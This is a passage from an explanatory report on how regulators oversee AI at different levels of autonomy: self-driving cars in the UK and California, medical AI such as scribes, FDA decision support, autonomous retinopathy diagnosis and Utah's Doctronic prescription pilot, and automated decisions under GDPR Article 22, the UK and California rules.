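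Some of these cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but need not watch the road. While the system drives, that person is immune from offences such as speeding and dangerous driving, but not from those involving insurance or seat belts. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

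Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the company at fault. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove that the software was defective before getting paid.

None of this protects the driver of a Level 2 car, who remains responsible throughout. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car without authorization in a way that could make people think it drives itself.

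The government plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that small taxi-like and bus-like services could start earlier, from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme and with no safety driver.

### One car, two sets of rules

Tesla's Model Y shows how much can depend on the mode. Owners use it with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and in January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides in Austin, Texas, with no employee in the car. In California, a car with one feature of each kind would be treated roughly as follows:

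| | Supervised (Level 2) | Driverless (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must watch the road | The driver | Nobody in the car |
| Who answers for a traffic violation | The driver | The manufacturer |
| Who pays after a crash | Usually the driver's insurer, though the maker may share liability | Usually the company or its insurer |
| Who reports a crash | The maker, to NHTSA, if it is serious | The maker, to NHTSA and the DMV, including many minor crashes |
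| Who can stop the system | The driver at any moment; NHTSA through a recall | The DMV and CPUC through the permits; NHTSA through a recall |

Until recently, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

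Requiring the driver to supervise doesn't always protect the maker in court. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. It put most of the blame on the driver, who was reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. Tesla's share of the damages, including punitive damages, came to about $243 million.

State officials can also act against a Level 2 system indirectly, through its advertising. In December 2025 the California DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, saying the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. Tesla changed its marketing and kept the licence. The DMV had no permit for the driving system itself that it could withdraw.

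Federal rules cover both driver assistance and driverless cars mainly through crash reporting, which NHTSA has required since 2021. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. For Levels 3 to 5, the company must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

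The federal crash reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. A robotaxi operator knows about nearly every crash in its fleet, but a carmaker may learn of one only if the car transmits data or a customer complains. A brand whose cars transmit data can therefore look more dangerous than one whose crashes go unnoticed. The reports also omit how far each system drove. California's 2026 rules partly fix this by requiring permit holders to report their mileage.

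### How California used its powers on Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, was the first company in California to get a permit to charge for driverless rides. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) limited it to 30 cars on some San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour.

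Less than two months later, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software did after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety by leaving the dragging out of its first account to officials. This automatically suspended Cruise's CPUC authority to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

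Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business. The DMV did not need a trial, or proof that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, to act. Resuming service would have been less straightforward. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), as a commissioner proposed it in September, notes that the agency's earlier decisions gave no clear procedure for restoring a suspended service.

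The suspension was a blunter response than the DMV's earlier one in 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists explicit powers to limit a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its cars can drive.

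The DMV placed this narrower kind of restriction on Waymo when it barred the company from the state's freeways starting on 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

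Waymo pointed out in a statement that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101 (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its robotaxis could still use city streets. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

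Cruise and Waymo both held the permits they needed when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and Waymo cars entered work zones, so prior approval had not caught either fault. The permits mattered more afterwards, because the DMV could quickly suspend or restrict them.

### Does removing the driver justify prior approval?

The case for treating driverless cars more strictly starts from the fact that they have no driver to correct the system's mistakes. If a Level 2 system steers toward a barrier, the driver can steer away. A driverless system's mistake may also recur across a fleet that runs the same software, as the three cars on Highway 101 suggest. Pedestrians cannot judge that software for themselves, and compensation comes too late for someone it kills. On this view, an official should check the software before it is used on public roads.

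Remote staff can advise a driverless car when it can't determine how to proceed, and California sets requirements for their training and qualifications. But these staff don't watch every car continuously, and advice sent over a mobile network is a poor substitute for a driver in the car who can brake.

Supervising drivers often fail to catch the system's mistakes, though the argument assumes that they will. In April 2024 NHTSA finished a review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. It set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data or Autopilot turned out to be irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467 (45%), the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

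Better driver monitoring might have helped. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems, including how well each detected a distracted driver. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable.

Professional safety drivers also lose attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Google had seen the problem years earlier, when it lent employees a driver assistance system and filmed them putting on makeup, using their phones and in one case sleeping. It dropped the product and focused on driverless cars, in the project that became Waymo.

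Here the driver supervises the system in name only, at motorway speed, and people who approve an AI agent's actions on a computer can gradually start doing the same. The problem probably gets worse as the system improves, because a driver who has seen no mistakes for 500 miles has little reason to expect one.

However, crash reports make driver supervision look less effective than it is. When a driver brakes in time, there is no crash and usually no record, so nobody can work out from NHTSA's 211 cases how often drivers catch the system's mistakes. The cases do show that drivers are an unreliable safeguard, which is a reason to check Level 2 systems before sale, as Europe does, but not to stop checking driverless ones.

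The safety record of the driverless fleets is a stronger challenge to prior approval. Waymo reported that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. An earlier study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage than human drivers would have produced.

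The company helped produce both results, and estimates of human crash rates involve judgment because people don't report every minor collision. Still, neither problem easily explains such large differences. The data provide much less evidence about deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even average human driving would have led to only one or two deaths over that distance. The data also provide little evidence about freeways, where Waymo began carrying public passengers only in November 2025.

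If these figures are roughly right, removing the driver did not make the roads more dangerous where Waymo operated. But Waymo expanded slowly, on roads it had mapped and tested, and partly under California's permits, so its record can't show what a less careful company would do without permits. The best available hint comes from Phoenix, where Waymo drove many of its miles under much lighter rules and still reported fewer injuries than human drivers. However, this was the same company, using software that also had to meet California's requirements.

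## Medical AI, from note-taking to autonomous diagnosis and prescribing

The rules for cars depend mostly on whether a driver has to watch the road. Medicine allows a finer comparison, because one clinic can use AI at every level of autonomy, from drafting notes to diagnosing disease. All eight of Fabric's health uses were regulated, but mostly under data protection law, which doesn't test whether a system's medical output is correct. Medical device law can require evidence that it is, but covers only some medical AI.

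### Note-takers

An AI note-taker, or ambient scribe, records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it, so the note-taker is human-approved AI. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical licensing board, lists note-taking among the benefits clinicians can already get from AI "when done well".

Countries disagree about whether an AI note-taker is a medical device. In the United States it generally isn't, because federal law excludes most software for administration and record-keeping. Australia's regulator counts a note-taker as a device if it proposes a diagnosis the clinician never mentioned, but not if it only transcribes or summarizes the conversation. In England, the NHS said in April 2025 guidance that products that summarize with generative AI are likely to be devices, and told hospitals to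 buy only those registered in at least Class I, the lowest risk class.

In England, the maker of most Class I devices declares that its own product meets the requirements and then registers it, and no outside body tests it first. Hospitals do much of the practical checking, and the NHS guidance asks them to assess clinical safety and data protection before they start using a product. Elsewhere, hospitals typically set similar conditions through their own policies and contracts, such as telling patients about the recording, limiting what the supplier may do with it, and making the clinician responsible for the signed note.

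That signature is the main protection against errors in the draft. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the transcripts they made with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, contained invented phrases or sentences. Newer models may do better, but a clinician still has to notice any errors. A drug the patient doesn't take may stand out, but a missing allergy is harder to notice because nothing in the draft points to it. Reading the draft carefully also uses up some of the time the software saves.

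### Decision support and the US exemption

Software that advises a doctor on a diagnosis or treatment might seem to need more outside checking than software that takes notes. In the United States, much of it needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

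1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

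A hypothetical program that suggests an antibiotic dose to a doctor, and shows the kidney test result and guideline behind it, would meet all four criteria. It would fail the fourth if it gave the dose without reasons, and the first if it diagnosed pneumonia from an X-ray, even if it explained its reasoning. It would also lose the exemption if it advised patients directly, because decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device, according to the research training provider CITI Program.

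The fourth criterion lets a qualified professional's review replace the regulator's. There is a good case for this, because the doctor knows things about the patient that no premarket test could cover and can lose their licence. A program that applies a published guideline also resembles a textbook, which doctors use without FDA approval.

However, this review can become a formality. A doctor with 10 minutes per patient may accept the suggested dose without opening the guideline, and the program stays exempt. The four criteria don't require anyone to measure how often doctors check or overrule the program's suggestions. An explanation may not help much, since a language model can write a convincing justification for a wrong answer.

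The FDA addressed this concern in its 2022 guidance on how it interprets the exemption. It treated software as a device if the software gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, partly because people tend to defer to a machine's answer. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with little basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

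On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They also call it unusual that the FDA made changes this large without first seeking public comment.

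The change seems defensible, because if a patient has only one sensible treatment, adding two worse ones to the list doesn't make the doctor think harder. But the FDA has relaxed its enforcement without any new evidence that doctors review single recommendations carefully, and it could reverse the change without a vote in Congress.

### Tools that flag scans for radiologists

A program that flags possible bleeding on a head scan is a device even though a radiologist reads every scan, because the exemption does not cover software intended to analyse medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Most makers of such tools get FDA clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's list of AI devices has well over 1,000 entries, most of them in radiology.

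After regulators clear a tool for sale, hospital staff still have to work out how far to rely on it. *Use First, Trust Later?* (Raz, 2025) describes interviews with 65 managers and physicians, mainly radiologists, at four Israeli hospitals that use AI for medical imaging. Many criticized the lack of clear rules for using the tools after purchase, but also said it left room to experiment.

The most common problem was false alerts. One physician filtered out bleeding alerts at night because the system was too sensitive, and did not rely on it for some trauma scans. Managers told physicians to adjust the alert threshold to their own needs. Hospitals also relied on "champions", experienced users who supervised the system and collected feedback for its maker. Some enjoyed feeling like part of the development team, while others worried about becoming the AI's quality testers.

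Even a good tool can produce many false alerts when most scans are healthy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and the tool catches 95% of those but also flags 10% of the healthy scans. It will raise 19 correct alerts and 98 false ones. If a radiologist raises the threshold so that the tool flags only 3% of healthy scans but catches 85% of the bleeds, false alerts fall to about 29 and missed bleeds rise from one to three.

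Changing the threshold is therefore a clinical decision about which mistakes to accept, and in these hospitals an individual physician could make it. In Fabric's terms, regulation governs the tool's sale, but an important part of its use is left to ad-hoc practice. Classifying the tool by the strictest rule would miss that practice.

Physicians came to trust the system by using it, learning where it failed and weighing its alerts against their own experience. But they could not teach it. Raz explains that premarket approval requires these systems to stop learning once they are in use, although their accuracy can drift as patients and scanners change. The FDA can approve a maker's planned updates in advance, which eases the problem but doesn't let hospitals retrain the tool themselves. Hospital managers chose the interviewees, and radiologists adopted AI early, so doctors elsewhere may be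 warier of it.

Radiologists can be sceptical of false alerts and still accept a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time, and inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 46% and 20%. No patients were at risk in the experiment, and the suggestions were wrong more often than a radiologist would accept from a real product. The result is still a serious problem for the theory behind the decision-support exemption, because many of these qualified professionals followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the whole image.

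### Diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye exam. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that tests for the disease in an ordinary doctor's office. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

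A staff member photographs both retinas and uploads the pictures. If the quality is good enough, the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should return in 12 months. The office can act on either result at once.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) report the study behind the authorization in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, without seeing the AI's results.

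Of the 900 participants, 819 had results that the researchers could compare:

| Reading centre's result | AI referred the patient | AI did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The system caught 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients, and correcting for this changed sensitivity to 87.2% and specificity to 90.7%. Both exceeded the minimums set before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

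Those minimums reflect the harm each kind of mistake can do. A false alarm means an unnecessary visit to a specialist, and about 27% of the referrals in the trial were false alarms. A missed case is worse, because the patient may go another year without treatment. About 4% of the people the system cleared had the disease.

The trial tested the whole procedure, including inexperienced staff and blurry photographs, because no doctor would be there to make up for its weaknesses. The FDA also limited the authorization to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it doesn't cover other eye diseases such as glaucoma. A regulator can test a narrow claim like this thoroughly, but it is much harder to test a chatbot that answers any medical question.

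The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed. This makes sense because a family doctor usually can't tell from a retinal photograph whether the software is wrong. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, has also argued that developers of autonomous AI should bear this liability. Britain's law on self-driving cars similarly makes a company responsible for the driving. In both cases the clinician or the person in the car keeps some duties, and a clinic is still responsible if it ignores a referral.

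### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions under a much looser arrangement. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific state rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time if the regulator for that field agrees. Doctronic, a health technology startup, signed such an agreement in October 2025, and its renewal service became public in January 2026.

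The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient verifies their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about the drug's effects, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

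The original list had 192 entries, including common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. It excluded controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs as a precaution. But it included blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

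Doctors' review loosens in three phases:

- Phase one: a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The agreement originally set this phase at 250 patients.
- Phase two: the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients.
- Phase three: doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 reviewed refills of its own and get the office's approval before it can advance. This keeps easy vitamin renewals from counting as evidence about blood thinners.

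Even so, 250 refills is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If doctors found no serious error in it, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the usual 95% upper limit, roughly three divided by the number of cases). An error that affected one refill in 500 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample.

#### The early results

The first five months of data look fairly good. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor supported renewal for 97% of the AI's recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about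 22 would have neither doctor's support.

The 97% figure overstates the system's performance. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, which makes it hard to spot a question it should have asked. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should be more informative.

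In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal. Reviewers considered 31% of those decisions too cautious, and a Doctronic founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This change may spare patients a needless wait, but the phase one results would then come from a more cautious system than the one that later runs without prior review.

After about three months, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's own analyses found no more than minor-to-moderate risk in cases where its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The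 office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The agreement uses how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate for Doctronic. For its second refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set the benchmark at more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the next. Doctronic's early results would not meet the first-phase benchmark if the two pilots measure agreement in the same way.

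#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press (2026) that the board had learned of the pilot from the news. Smith, a family doctor, pointed out that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' conditions have often changed when they return after six months.

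The state refused the next day. Officials said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every refill. They also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports monthly, and that the AI office can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the pilot itself. It has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

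The state's answer works for phase one but doesn't address much of the objection, which was about renewals issued without a doctor reviewing them first. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would then become "episodic rather than continuous". In July, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

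Medical organizations have mostly sided with the board. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk, and the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Supporters of AI prescribing point out that doctors have an economic interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but that doesn't make Smith's example about blood thinners less plausible.

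In Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, health law professor Michelle Mello argues that patients who skip a visit to renew a drug also lose a chance for preventive care, a drawback that agreement rates can't measure. But according to the agreement, doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and for those patients the AI's questions could be an improvement. The comparison also has to include people who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment, a particular concern in rural Utah.

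#### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. Patients can still sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance or set aside its own funds. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible doctors as "untouched", but the signed agreement suspends enforcement of several conduct rules against a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, that doctor may never see most of the renewals issued under their name.

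Nobody knows yet how courts would divide the blame. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have hardly had to consider such claims. Mello thinks most of the drugs on Doctronic's list are low risk, but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use.

The pilot's status under federal law is also uncertain. Doctronic's chatbot deals with patients directly, which would normally put it outside the decision-support exemption. The company says its AI practises medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbot. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote an analysis of the pilot for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says in a University of Illinois article that the pilot might violate federal law and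 that the agency might choose not to enforce it.

Utah has also gone beyond renewals by authorizing Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and issue first prescriptions for creams and gels. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription, compared with one for Doctronic's renewals. The company can apply to move to review after the fact once the AI has agreed with doctors at least 95% of the time and missed none of its mandatory stopping points over hundreds of cases. Both pilots start with the same level of autonomy, so the extra doctor reflects the greater risk of starting a new treatment.

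### Where oversight rises with autonomy

The US rules for these uses get stricter as the professional's role shrinks, but only up to a point:

| Use | Professional's check on each output | FDA's role |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | Before the note takes effect | Generally none |
| Exempt decision support | Before treatment | None |
| Scan-flagging tool | The radiologist reads the scan | Clearance before sale |
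| Retinopathy system | None before the result | Authorization after a clinical trial |
| Doctronic, phase one | Before the drug is renewed | No authorization |
| Doctronic, phase three | A monthly sample, after renewal | No authorization |

Autonomy does affect the rules for decision-support software, which loses its exemption if a professional can't review the basis for its advice or if it advises patients instead of professionals. But tools that flag scans need clearance however closely a radiologist checks them, because the kind of data matters more than who decides.

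Doctronic is an exception in the other direction, because doctors check fewer of its renewals as its autonomy rises. Its AI does need the state's permission to advance to each phase, much as a robotaxi company needs a new permit to remove its safety driver. On Fabric's scale, Doctronic in phase three and the retinopathy system would both count as autonomous AI under regulation. The FDA required the retinopathy system to meet fixed minimums in a trial before clinics could use it without a specialist, whereas Utah suspended the rules that would have blocked Doctronic and is gathering much of its evidence from patients who already use the service.

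## Automated decisions about people

Under the US exemption for medical software, a tool can avoid FDA regulation if a doctor can review the basis of its advice. European data protection law has a similar rule for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. A company has special duties if no person takes a meaningful part in the decision, and may avoid them by adding a reviewer. This fits one explanation for Fabric's results, that autonomy triggers rules. It also gives companies a reason to pay someone just to approve the system's decisions.

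### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22, which GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, lists three conditions for the Article to apply:

- Someone takes a decision about an individual.
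- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person or predict their behaviour.
- The decision has a legal effect on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Ending someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives online credit refusals and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects. A film recommendation would almost never have either kind of effect.

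There are three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automation must include suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face tighter limits.

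Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats the Article as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. A lender therefore breaks the law if it makes automated decisions that the Article covers and no exception applies, even if no applicant complains.

The difficult word in the Article is "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A click alone doesn't count as intervention, since that would make the Article very easy to avoid, and a company can't get around it by fabricating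 human involvement.

In 2023, a Dutch appeal court applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention in three of the four cases, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The drivers would have struggled to prove any of this because Uber held the records.

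### When a credit score is the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores to decide on loans. An applicant known in the case as OQ was refused a loan by a bank and asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

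The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The referring German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the ruling can apply even if bank staff take part in the decision.

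The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling makes it harder for two companies to split a decision so that neither is responsible for it.

The Court of Justice's ruling didn't settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. The Court of Justice also didn't say how often a bank must follow a score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it. A bank that follows the score 99% of the time almost certainly qualifies, but one that follows it 70% of the time may not.

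### Britain allows more automation

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

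The larger change is that a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate most decisions. It only has to tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tight limits remain for sensitive data. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

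With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. This power could settle hard cases quickly, but a future minister could use it to count a very light check as meaningful. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the data protection regulator published draft guidance in March 2026.

The same section of the Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would avoid that label even if an officer could intervene but never did. Fabric's human oversight levels work the same way. For most other organizations, British law requires the human involvement to be meaningful.

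### California narrows its definition

California's privacy regulations cover automated decision-making technology in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. In 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) proposed to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review's *California's privacy regulator had busy November*. The agency's next draft (CPPA, 2024) was narrower, covering technology that executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially" facilitated it, for instance by being a key factor in a person's decision.

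A public comment to the CPPA objected that the agency was trying to regulate human decisions, when its power was to regulate automated ones. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They apply whether or not a business calls the technology AI, as the CPPA told another commenter. The agency's board approved the rules on 24 July 2025, in a vote that Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated decision making under the microscope* (2025) describes as unanimous.

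A business avoids these rules if a person is sufficiently involved. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes a three-part test. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

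A business that fails any part must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person. The regulations took effect at the start of 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

### The EU amendment is still under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Today, a company's claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract may fail if a person could have decided just as effectively. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

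Turki reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the change to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position. Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a person could have done the work. The drivers could still have asked for human intervention, because the proposal keeps that safeguard, but only after losing their accounts.

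Member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, first removed the change from their draft, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. A later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), circulated in May and brought back a revised Article 22. This draft again words the article as a right, but its explanatory text still lets a company automate a decision that a person could have taken.

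EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament had not done so when Rijo reported the Council's agreement (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). It was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

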